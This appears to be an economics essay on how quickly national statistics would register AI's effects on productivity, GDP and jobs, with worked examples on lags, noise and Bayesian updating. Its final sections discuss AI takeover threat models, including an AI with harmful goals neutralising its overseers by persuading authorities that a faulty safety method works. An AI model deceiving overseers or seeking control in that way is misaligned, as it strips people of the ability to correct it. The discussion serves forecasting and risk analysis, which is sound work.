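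Spending is also a poor measure of how intensively firms use AI, because token prices change. In October 2026, Ramp's customers increased their spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5 to 2 per cent, but the average price of a token fell by 21 per cent. This implies that they used over a quarter more tokens than in September. Some of the fall in price probably came from customers switching to cheaper models, so the extra tokens were not all of the same quality. Even so, spending figures alone would have hidden most of the growth in use.

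### What has happened to productivity?

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Headlines such as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) used the annualised rate, which is how much productivity would rise in a year if every quarter were like this one. Productivity actually rose by about 0.9 per cent in that quarter, and by only about 1.2 per cent over the other three quarters combined.

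The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but growth over the whole year was only 1.9 per cent.

Productivity growth of 2.1 per cent is well above the 1.5 per cent of the early 1990s and a little below the 2.4 per cent of the computer boom that followed. However, AI can't have started the improvement. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, and in September of that year fewer than 4 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

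AI may have contributed since then. Workers surveyed by Bick, Blandin and Deming in late 2024 reported time savings from generative AI equal to 1.4 per cent of all working hours. Turning all of that time into extra output would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Yet 89 per cent of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on their firms' productivity over the previous three years. Both groups could be right. Workers may have spent some of the saved time on longer breaks or less useful work, and an executive would find a 1 per cent gain hard to notice.

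The executives expect AI to have a larger effect soon. Those in the United States predict that it will raise their firms' productivity by 2.25 per cent over three years, or about 0.75 per cent a year. That annual gain would be more than steam ever added in Britain, but less than information technology added in the late 1990s.

So far, productivity has grown fastest in a small part of the economy. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, grew by 13.7 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Since 2010, growth has averaged 7.7 per cent in the sector and 1.2 per cent in the whole economy.

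The sector has 1.8 per cent of jobs, but its workers produce about four times as much as the average worker, so it makes roughly 7 per cent of the country's output. If its productivity grows 6 percentage points faster than usual, that adds about 0.4 points to national growth. By this rough calculation, the sector would account for nearly half of the economy's improvement on its average since 2010.

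The information sector's gains may not come from using AI. A data centre needs few workers once it is running, and the computing power it sells counts as the sector's output. If AI companies rent more of it to train models, the sector's output per worker rises even if no publisher or telephone company has found a use for AI. In manufacturing, which led the surge of the 1920s, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

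### How much growth comes from building data centres?

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes much of this to AI. Investment rose at a rate of 12.7 per cent, almost entirely because of AI, while construction of business buildings unrelated to AI has been falling since the start of 2025. Consumer spending rose at a rate of 3.8 per cent, which Baker thinks owes more to stock market gains than to wages.

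This growth would appear in GDP even if nobody ever used the data centres, because a data centre counts as investment when a company builds it. Any benefit to its users comes later. The boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to make other firms more productive, as was also true of the building of Britain's early railways.

AI investment directly adds less to American GDP than the amount invested, because some of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million because another country produced the chips. GDP therefore rises by only $40 million. Real imports rose at a rate of 19.7 per cent in the quarter, mostly because of chips and related products, so the subtraction is large.

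The data-centre boom also competes with other investment for workers and equipment. Baker cites reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers, and the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent after falling for decades. Other firms now have to pay more for computers, so building data centres may be slowing the spread of other technology.

### Is Britain different?

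British output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, as output rose by 2.0 per cent and hours worked fell by 0.5 per cent (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026, *Q3 2026*). This was slightly more than the rise in the United States. In the third quarter alone it rose by 1.3 per cent, compared with about 0.9 per cent in the United States. *Q3 2026* mentions a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI may partly explain Britain's good quarter. But American firms report more AI use than British ones, so if AI were the main cause, the United States should probably have done better.

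The British figures also depend heavily on how statisticians count hours. Output per hour was 8.8 per cent higher than in 2019 under the method that the Office for National Statistics has just adopted, but only 3.4 per cent higher under the old method, which was based on a household survey. The 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the estimate of hours and is several times larger than the gain that executives expect from AI over the next three years.

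### Have people lost their jobs?

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 per cent reported an increase, 2.6 per cent a decrease and 94.6 per cent no change. Two years later, Tabarrok reports, the figures were 2.3, 2.0 and 95.7 per cent. Weighting the answers by employment makes almost no difference. This is direct evidence from a very large sample, but it relies on managers knowing what would have happened without AI. A manager who would otherwise have hired two more people may well answer "no change".

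Among firms where AI has taken over some of an employee's tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent. But such firms are only a tenth of those using AI, so the 7.1 per cent amounts to about one American firm in 700.

Denmark has better records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, such as accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to payroll data. They compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who did and did not use chatbots, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Their survey identifies who used AI, whereas most other researchers have to guess. However, the data end in 2024, before agents could do much office work.

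The most worrying evidence concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of workers. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The comparison adjusts for anything that affected all jobs at a firm, so a firm-wide hiring freeze cannot explain the result.

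The study doesn't observe whether a firm used AI, though, but infers it from each occupation's exposure. The exposure scores that Bick and colleagues tested explain 5 to 53 per cent of the differences in adoption between occupations. Technology firms also hired many young programmers during the pandemic, then stopped when interest rates rose. If they cut programmers more than other staff, the figures would show much the same pattern.

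By contrast, *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), a study by Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, reports that employment grew by 10 per cent at firms that adopted AI, and that entry-level hiring increased too. The study linked the AI spending of 21,000 American firms to records of their staff. Growing firms tend to buy more of everything, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Adopters could also have grown by taking business from competitors. If one accounting firm uses AI to win customers from another, the first may hire while the second lays people off, and a study of adopters would count only the hiring.

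Call centres are a natural place to look for job losses because chatbots can already do much of the work. But among Ramp's customers, customer support still made up only 0.8 per cent of classified AI spending in June 2026, before rising to 13.3 per cent in October. If other firms were similar, heavy spending on AI for customer support is too recent for much of its effect to appear in employment figures.

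Together, these studies make it very unlikely that AI had greatly reduced total employment by early 2026. Serious job losses in particular groups are still possible, and even the Census data contain a hint that deeper adoption might lead to job cuts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report cuts if they used AI in more of their functions or invested more in their operations to use it. There was no such link at firms where workers simply used AI in their own tasks, which is still more common.

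## How late do national statistics register a change, and how far should calm figures reassure?

American productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That matches its average since 1947, but it does not rule out a transformative change already under way, because national figures respond late to a new technology. At first the technology affects only a small share of the economy's costs, and firms spend time on preparations that statisticians do not count as output. Goods and services that become cheap also count for less in GDP, and random swings hide the trend.

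### A large saving on a small share of costs

The formula that Bick and colleagues use for AI's effect on productivity can be simplified for costs by multiplying the share of costs that a technology affects by the percentage it saves on them. Suppose paperwork accounts for 5 per cent of all costs and AI makes it 30 per cent cheaper. The economy gains 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent in total. That would be a very large change for people who work in paperwork, but if it takes ten years, it adds only 0.15 percentage points a year to national productivity growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

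Baily and colleagues cite a 1978 paper by the economist Charles Hulten for the principle that a technology's potential effect grows as people use it more widely. Even if paperwork became free, this economy would gain only about 5 per cent.

The same arithmetic can make rapid change look harmless at first. Suppose AI touches 5 per cent of costs in the first year and that share doubles annually to 10, 20 and 40 per cent, while the saving stays at 30 per cent. The total gain is 1.5 per cent after one year, 3 per cent after two, 6 per cent after three and 12 per cent after four. In each of the first two years, growth is about 1.5 points higher than usual, which happens often enough by chance. It is about 3 points higher in the third year and 6 points higher in the fourth.

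### The productivity J-curve

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each produce goods worth £100,000 a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to reorganise the firm around AI. Measured output falls from £10 million to £9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But the firm has produced a new way of working, which is as much an asset as a new machine. If that asset is worth the £1 million of goods the firm gave up, its true output has not fallen.

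The next year all 100 people make goods again, and the new methods raise output to £11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 22 per cent, although the firm makes only 10 per cent more than it did at the start. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, list what national accounts leave out. Statisticians now count most software and research as investment, but not training, design, market research or the reorganisation of a business. The three economists also give an equation for the effect on total factor productivity. Leaving out a small correction, it is

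measured growth = true growth − *w*(*n* − *v*) + *sr*

Here *w* is uncounted investment as a share of output, *n* is the growth rate of that investment and *v* is the growth rate of measured output. The last term covers the assets firms have already built, where *s* is those assets' share of income and *r* is their growth rate.

Suppose true productivity growth is 1 per cent a year. Uncounted investment is 4 per cent of output and grows by 25 per cent a year, while measured output grows by 2 per cent. Leaving out this investment lowers measured productivity growth by 0.04 × (25 − 2), or about 0.9 percentage points. If the uncounted assets earn 3 per cent of income and grow by 10 per cent a year, they add back 0.3 points, so measured productivity growth is 0.4 per cent. Later, the investment grows only as fast as output and no longer lowers the measure. The assets now earn 6 per cent of income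 and grow by 5 per cent a year, which adds 0.3 points. Measured productivity growth is then 1.3 per cent, although the true rate is still 1 per cent.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applies this idea to the computer age. After adjusting for the uncounted investment that went with hardware and software, it estimates that American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap had opened evenly over 25 years, true growth would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than official growth.

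Corrado and colleagues are less convinced. Using data that include more kinds of intangible investment, they found much investment that official figures miss but "little sign of a 'J-curve' effect" on productivity growth. Both findings could be right if uncounted investment grows steadily, because official figures would then understate growth by a similar amount every year. The gap between measured and actual productivity can become large this way without any visible dip or rebound in growth.

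The most direct evidence for AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. About 23 per cent of plants used AI in 2021, for example to inspect products or schedule maintenance. Plants that used more of it were less productive at first. Total factor productivity was 1.3 per cent lower with each increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between plants, in the paper's index of AI use.

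Plants that adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so McElheran and colleagues also compared plants according to whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back. This comparison gives a loss of about 44 per cent. They think the figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having that expertise, not to firms that were well prepared for AI. It is so large that it may also reflect other differences between plants with and without AI skills.

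The gains came later. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in output per hour from 2017 to 2021. This comparison covers only plants that survived, so it probably overstates the benefit of AI somewhat.

McElheran and colleagues do not think the early losses were mainly a measurement error. Plants that used AI had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and cut staff. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Productivity really did fall at these plants, whereas the dip in the invented firm's measured productivity hid a valuable asset. Both kinds of dip delay the signal in national figures, but a real loss does not indicate that unmeasured gains are building up.

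A J-curve also probably explains little of the calm in today's figures. Most American firms that use AI have changed nothing about their business to use it, as the previous section described, so they cannot be losing much output to reorganisation. If they do start to reorganise, national productivity may worsen before it improves.

### Why cheap goods count for less

Real GDP combines the growth of millions of products, weighting each by what people currently spend on it. If AI makes a product very cheap, people may spend less on it in total even though they use far more of it, and its growth then counts for less and less in GDP.

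Suppose people spend 2 per cent of their money on translation. Every year its price halves and they buy 40 per cent more of it, while the rest of the economy stays the same. Translation adds about 0.8 points to growth in the first year, 0.2 points in the fifth and 0.03 in the tenth. By then people buy 29 times as much translation as at the start, but it has raised GDP by only about 2.6 per cent over the ten years. Measured at first-year prices, the increase would be 56 per cent.

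The low weight that GDP gives to services AI has made cheap is mostly sensible. A company that once paid £500 to have a contract translated would pay much less for a translation of its canteen menu, so the extra translations are worth less than the first ones. But the low weight makes GDP a poor measure of what AI can do, because growth depends increasingly on housing, haircuts and other things that AI has not made cheap.

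Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared prices and spending for 89 kinds of American consumption since 1929. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, which lowered overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But information technology's share of spending rose as its prices fell. If people respond to cheap AI in the same way as they did to cheap information technology, AI's weight in GDP will grow.

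Measurement problems also matter less for products that businesses buy. If statisticians underestimate the value of the AI an insurer uses, the insurer still produces more with the same measured inputs, and the gain appears in the insurance industry's measured productivity. Nordhaus looked for such gains outside information technology and found no broad acceleration up to 2014.

### How long did economists take to notice the 1990s surge?

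American productivity growth rose from about 1.5 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent in the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that economists published at the time. The table gives forecasts of long-run productivity growth, in per cent a year, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and a survey of professional forecasters. The last column gives the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 as it stood when each forecast came out.

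| Early in | CBO | CEA | Survey | Growth in 1996, as then published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Forecasters slightly cut their estimates of productivity growth just as the surge was starting, and made most of their upward revision in 2000, four or five years later. Their error was understandable, because the official figures in early 1997 showed that productivity growth had slowed. Statisticians did not report until 1999 that 1996 had been a strong year.

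Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts closely:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The small multiplier means that forecasters treated most of any surprise as noise. If growth rises permanently by 1 percentage point, the rule raises the estimate of long-run growth by 0.1 points after a year and by less than 0.5 points after five. Data revisions added to the delay. The rule gives long-run growth of 1.0 per cent using the figures available in early 1997, but 1.7 per cent using the revised figures for the same years.

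The 1970s slowdown took just as long to recognise. Productivity growth slowed sharply in about 1973, but the CEA lowered its estimate in steps, from 2.8 per cent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, report a widespread belief that this mistake led policymakers to set interest rates too low and so contributed to double-digit inflation.

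Even after economists accepted that productivity was growing faster, they disagreed about why. Nordhaus (2002) describes Robert Gordon's argument that, after correcting for the business cycle and changes in measurement, productivity growth had not rebounded outside the computer industry. A similar dispute about AI seems likely. A finance ministry might accept that growth had risen but attribute it to data-centre construction.

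Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the delay by tracking pay and consumer spending per hour of work alongside productivity. They argue that all three should grow in line with one another over long periods, so together they reveal the trend sooner than productivity alone. Their model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period, with a trend of 2.9 per cent a year, rather than a low-growth one, with a trend of 1.3 per cent. Given the data available at the time, it detected the 1990s surge within two years. *Tracking the new economy*, an earlier paper on this approach, reports that productivity data alone provide too little evidence of such a change.

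Kahn and Rich had the benefit of hindsight, because they designed the model after the surge. It did badly on its next test. In mid-2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth, but statisticians then revised their pay figures upwards, and by November 2006 it again indicated that the strong trend would continue. Growth had already slowed by then. Syverson (2022), in slides on *The Productivity J-Curve*, dates the slowdown in most rich countries to after 2004. The mid-2005 signal was therefore probably right, even though better data reversed it.

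AI could also break the link between productivity and pay that the model depends on. If AI replaces workers, productivity may rise much faster than pay, and slow pay growth would make a real boom look temporary. Workers received 53.0 per cent of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947.

Revisions to productivity figures are still large enough to matter. BLS (2026) cut its estimate of annualised productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, and later raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. In November it lowered its estimate of 2025 productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent. Figures can also arrive late, as when a government shutdown delayed those for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity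 rebounds* (2026).

### How large must a change be to stand out?

Suppose quarterly productivity growth, at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 3 points around its average. The average of several quarters is steadier than a single quarter, and its standard error is 3 divided by the square root of the number of quarters. A common test is whether a change exceeds two standard errors, since chance alone rarely produces one that large. This gives

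quarters needed = (2 × standard deviation / rise in growth)²

A 1-point rise therefore needs (2 × 3 / 1)² = 36 quarters, or nine years. A 5-point rise needs only two quarters.

Official figures are noisier than that. Kahn and Rich put the standard deviation of quarterly growth at nearly 4 percentage points for 1947 to 2006, and growth was either negative or above 5 per cent in 43 per cent of quarters. The table compares the two assumptions.

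| Rise in growth (points) | Quarters needed if the standard deviation is 3 | Quarters needed if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 144 | 256 |
| 1 | 36 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 29 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |

The lower assumption may still be closer to the truth for this purpose, because a bad quarter often precedes a good one and some of the noise cancels out over a year. Edge and colleagues report that productivity growth has a standard deviation about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, which were roughly 1.5 points. If that figure is for annual growth, a 1-point rise again takes nine years to detect. The formula also fits the surge of the 1990s, which forecasters took four or five years to recognise. It gives four to seven years for a rise of 1.5 points.

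The formula assumes that the figures are final and that we know the old growth rate, so real delays could be longer. In the example of AI and paperwork, the gain of 0.15 points a year lasted ten years but would need 400 years to pass the test. Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.7 points higher than in the previous business cycle. Even with the lower standard deviation, that difference would need 73 quarters to pass, and only 27 have elapsed.

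National figures detect small changes very poorly but enormous ones fairly well, so they could still give useful warning if growth takes long enough to go from noticeable to transformative.

### How much warning could growth figures give?

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose AI's contribution to growth doubles every year, and call it noticeable at 1 percentage point and transformative at 20. Going from 1 to 20 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings, or about 4.3 years (52 months).

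The recognition lag shortens the warning time. An economist who applies the two-standard-error test to recent quarters, with a standard deviation of 3 points, would detect the change about 24 months after AI's contribution reached 1 point. By then the contribution would be nearly 4 points, and 28 months of warning would remain. If officials took four years to accept the change, as forecasters did in the 1990s, they would have four months.

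If the contribution doubles every six months, everything happens faster, but the recognition lag does not shrink as much as the time available:

| Doubling time | From 1 to 20 points | Warning with the statistical test | Warning with a four-year recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 52 months | 28 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 26 months | 11 months | −22 months |

Halving the doubling time cuts the warning time from the statistical test by more than half. The four-year lag is probably too pessimistic for such rapid growth, because nobody would need four years to notice a 10-point rise. But the test also assumes that governments act as soon as the figures pass a statistical threshold, which few do.

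If AI's contribution doubled only every three years, it would take 13 years to go from 1 to 20 points, and the test would give more than nine years of warning. Growth figures are therefore most useful if the transformation is slow. They also can't warn of dangers that arrive before AI has much effect on GDP, as some may.

### What are calm figures worth as evidence?

Calm figures still tell us something, because they are less likely if a transformation is near. Bayes's rule shows how much they should change our minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI is near. They expect calm figures with a probability of 60 per cent if it is near and 90 per cent if it is not. After seeing calm figures, the probability that it is near is

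(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 = 22 per cent

In 100 worlds that fit this person's beliefs, transformation is near in 30, and 18 of those have calm figures. It is not near in the other 70, and 63 of those have calm figures. Someone who sees calm figures could be in any of the 81 worlds that have them, and transformation is near in 18 of those.

The result depends mostly on how likely calm figures are just before a transformation:

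| Chance of calm figures if transformation is near | Chance that it is near, after calm figures |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent |

In the top row, calm figures are equally likely either way, so they provide no information. This row roughly represents someone who thinks AI will spread slowly and defines transformative AI by what it can do in a laboratory. People who expect AI to spread quickly can take more comfort from calm figures than people who expect long delays.

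Later calm quarters add much less evidence than the first. If the figures are calm because firms have not reorganised, they will probably be calm next quarter for the same reason. Applying the rule four times would lower the probability too far, from 30 to about 8 per cent, because it treats each quarter as separate evidence.

Calm figures would be far more reassuring if transformation meant very fast growth and could arrive only by a smooth climb. Suppose AI will add 20 points to growth two years from now, and its contribution doubles every year until then. It would already be adding 5 points, and would have added an average of about 3.6 over the past year. With quarterly noise of 3 points, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that growth over that year would be no higher than its old average, so a year of growth that low would almost rule out this path.

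But growth might instead jump suddenly, after figures that look completely normal. If there is an even chance of that, a year of growth at or below the old average lowers the probability of transformation only from 30 to 18 per cent. How far calm figures should reassure us therefore depends largely on how confident we are that weaker AI will spread widely before transformative AI exists, and we cannot settle that question with productivity figures.

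### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

More specific figures might be better evidence. Nordhaus's 2017 paper tests whether the American economy is approaching a singularity, which he defines as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. In his model, the economy produces goods with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If businesses can easily replace labour with information capital (an elasticity of substitution above one), growth accelerates without limit. Otherwise, improvements in computers eventually stop raising growth.

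The acceleration can be slow to appear. In one simulation, where the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Long before then, a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus therefore looked for six signs, in data that run to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
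|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous, since the elasticity is close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80 per cent until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80 per cent for more than a century |
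| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | No |

Nordhaus uses the 80 per cent mark because growth in the simulation passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches that level. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats the results as rejecting four of the six predictions. That overstates the findings of Nordhaus's revised paper, where three results are negative and the evidence on substitution is ambiguous. The substitution test matters most because the whole model depends on substitution.

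Nordhaus's test of capital's share counts all income that does not go to labour as capital's, which makes the latest figure 47 per cent. At his rate of increase, 0.47 points a year, the share would reach 80 per cent in about 70 years, around 2097. That date has barely changed with more than a decade of new data, which cover the period when generative AI arrived.

These tests are good at detecting a gradual replacement of labour by capital. Capital's share would have to rise another 33 points before growth became explosive in the way the model describes, and economists would notice that. But the share can also rise for reasons other than AI. Nordhaus admits that nobody fully understands why it has risen, and housing and measurement errors may explain part of the increase.

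The dates are much less reliable than the tests because they come from extending past trends at a constant rate, and a singularity is by definition a break from such trends. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane's crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite, which no one would have predicted by extending the trend from the first change.

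## Could AI have decisive effects before it has spread through the economy?

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the worst dangers of AI might arrive before it has much effect on economic growth. He was concerned with the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. It might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, or it might come years earlier if weaker AI had already set events on a bad course. People would probably lose their influence gradually, over months or years.

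He first argues that if world growth rises sharply in the next couple of decades, AI will almost certainly be the cause, because fusion power, space mining and the other candidates are unlikely to raise growth that soon. Growth will therefore rise some time after AI gains the abilities needed to raise it. AI's abilities would also cause a point of no return, but the abilities and the delay might be different.

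In the notation used earlier, useful AI takes *U* + *S* years to show up in growth figures, while the dangerous ability arrives *g* years after the useful one and does its damage *D* years later. The point of no return comes first if

*g* + *D* < *U* + *S*

Suppose *U* + *S* is 12 years. If *g* is 3 and *D* is 2, the point of no return comes seven years before anyone can see the growth. If *g* is 15 instead, people can see the growth five years before the point of no return. Kokotajlo accepts that either could come first, and thinks it reasonably likely that the point of no return does. But his argument that GDP is a poor guide requires only that the gap between the two be large and hard to predict.

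### How could it happen without growth?

AI could have decisive effects before it spreads through the economy by enabling a political or military takeover. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy. A system that cost $1 million a day would cost as much per year as about 6,000 people paid $60,000 each, so no firm would use it for office work. It could still be worth running as the secret adviser to a political faction. Takeovers can also be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many companies need to design a product and build a factory for it.

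Kokotajlo points out that an AI with harmful goals would only need to neutralise the people trying to restrain it, and might not have to seize anything. For example, it could persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method worked, a claim many respected people would probably already be making.

The most powerful AI might also never go on sale. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best research for themselves, and growth would stay low because nobody else could use it.

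Research tools could also improve faster than products spread. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every six months and each takes five years to affect national growth. By the time the first generation affects growth, laboratories will have developed ten more, any of which could be dangerous.

Kokotajlo lists several more routes, including AI persuasion that damages public debate and weapons that spread to too many people. He argues that having many routes makes it more likely that at least one comes before growth. Five independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each would give a 41 per cent chance of at least one, but his routes are not independent. Several of them require AI that is very good at strategy or persuasion, and if that turns out to be hard, those routes all become less likely.

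### Did European conquest come before growth?

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and coerced many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia that they did not rule. He thinks the rest of the world had by then passed something like a point of no return. Yet the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world economic growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Europeans had secured their power with better ships and weapons long before technology made the average person much richer.

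He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. It has no obvious counterpart to an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and other analogies might fit better. For example, the internet might correspond to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine. In that case, the conquest stage is already under way and looks fairly mild.

The dates are also disputed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. On one rough set of estimates, world population grew by 0.09 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.18 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700. England's growth rose more. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the precedent. The precedent may still be of some use, because although the doubling is obvious to historians, nobody alive in 1650 could have measured it.

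### Christiano's expectation

Christiano expects much more warning from the economy. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. The statistical test in the previous section would detect a jump to that rate within a single quarter.

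Christiano reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one and is usually almost as useful. He expects someone to build AI that can double the economy in four years before anyone builds AI that can do it in one, and he expects firms to have strong reasons to use the earlier AI. He thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

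World output has mostly sped up gradually. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* compares the length of each doubling of world output with the one before. From 1100 to 1913, each doubling was between two and three times as fast as the last, and since then none has been even twice as fast. Output now takes about 24 years to double, so a doubling twice as fast would take 12. Davidson's best guess is that AI will produce a couple of doublings that are each three or four times as fast as the one before. He also gives more than a 20 per cent chance to one over eight times as fast, which would take growth from 3 per cent to at least 26 per cent with nothing in between.

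The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the question with Christiano, expected no such build-up. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano argued against Yudkowsky but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

By November 2026, Paul Christiano expected very powerful AI soon. In a lecture reported by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of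 a takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1.

If superintelligence did arrive within a year, the economy would be growing at an ordinary rate when it arrived. Output might still double over four years before it doubled in one, as Christiano's criterion requires, because factories and power stations take time to build. But that four-year doubling would come after superintelligence, so it could not serve as a warning.

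### Wouldn't useful AI come first?

Kokotajlo argues that AI could reach the first point of no return before it visibly raises world growth, because raising growth takes a great many useful abilities at once. If AI has to automate, say, 30 per cent of human tasks before growth visibly rises, it may by then have learned enough to be dangerous in at least one way. He is answering the objection that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be dangerous, so some extra growth would probably come first.

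The strength of this reply depends on how many tasks AI must learn for each route to disaster. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, AI learns them in random order, and growth becomes visible once it has learned 30. Suppose also that there are three routes to disaster. If each requires one particular task, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one route becomes possible before growth is visible. If each requires two, the chance falls to 24 per cent, and if each requires five, it is under 1 per cent. A takeover probably requires many skills, while a cyberattack may require very few.

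AI does not learn tasks in random order, though. It became good at programming and mathematics well before it could clean a hotel room. Programming is useful for cyberattacks, while tasks like cleaning hotel rooms make up much of GDP, so this order probably supports Kokotajlo's view on cyberattacks.

Another objection is that weaker systems would already be earning large sums, so their revenue would warn us before dangerous systems arrived. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and considers the market value of leading AI companies a much better indicator than GDP. A very large AI industry can still be a tiny share of the world economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year would make a company one of the largest in the world, but it is only 0.1 per cent of world output of about $100 trillion.

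Physical bottlenecks are the hardest objection to assess, because they slow some routes more than others. In the model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited thinking by AI would raise GDP only about fourfold if the world's machines, buildings and technology stayed as they were. No amount of intelligence can replace the bricks in a house. (The limit is still much higher than the 19 to 80 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, probably in part because Davidson counts the thinking in physical jobs as cognitive work, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.)

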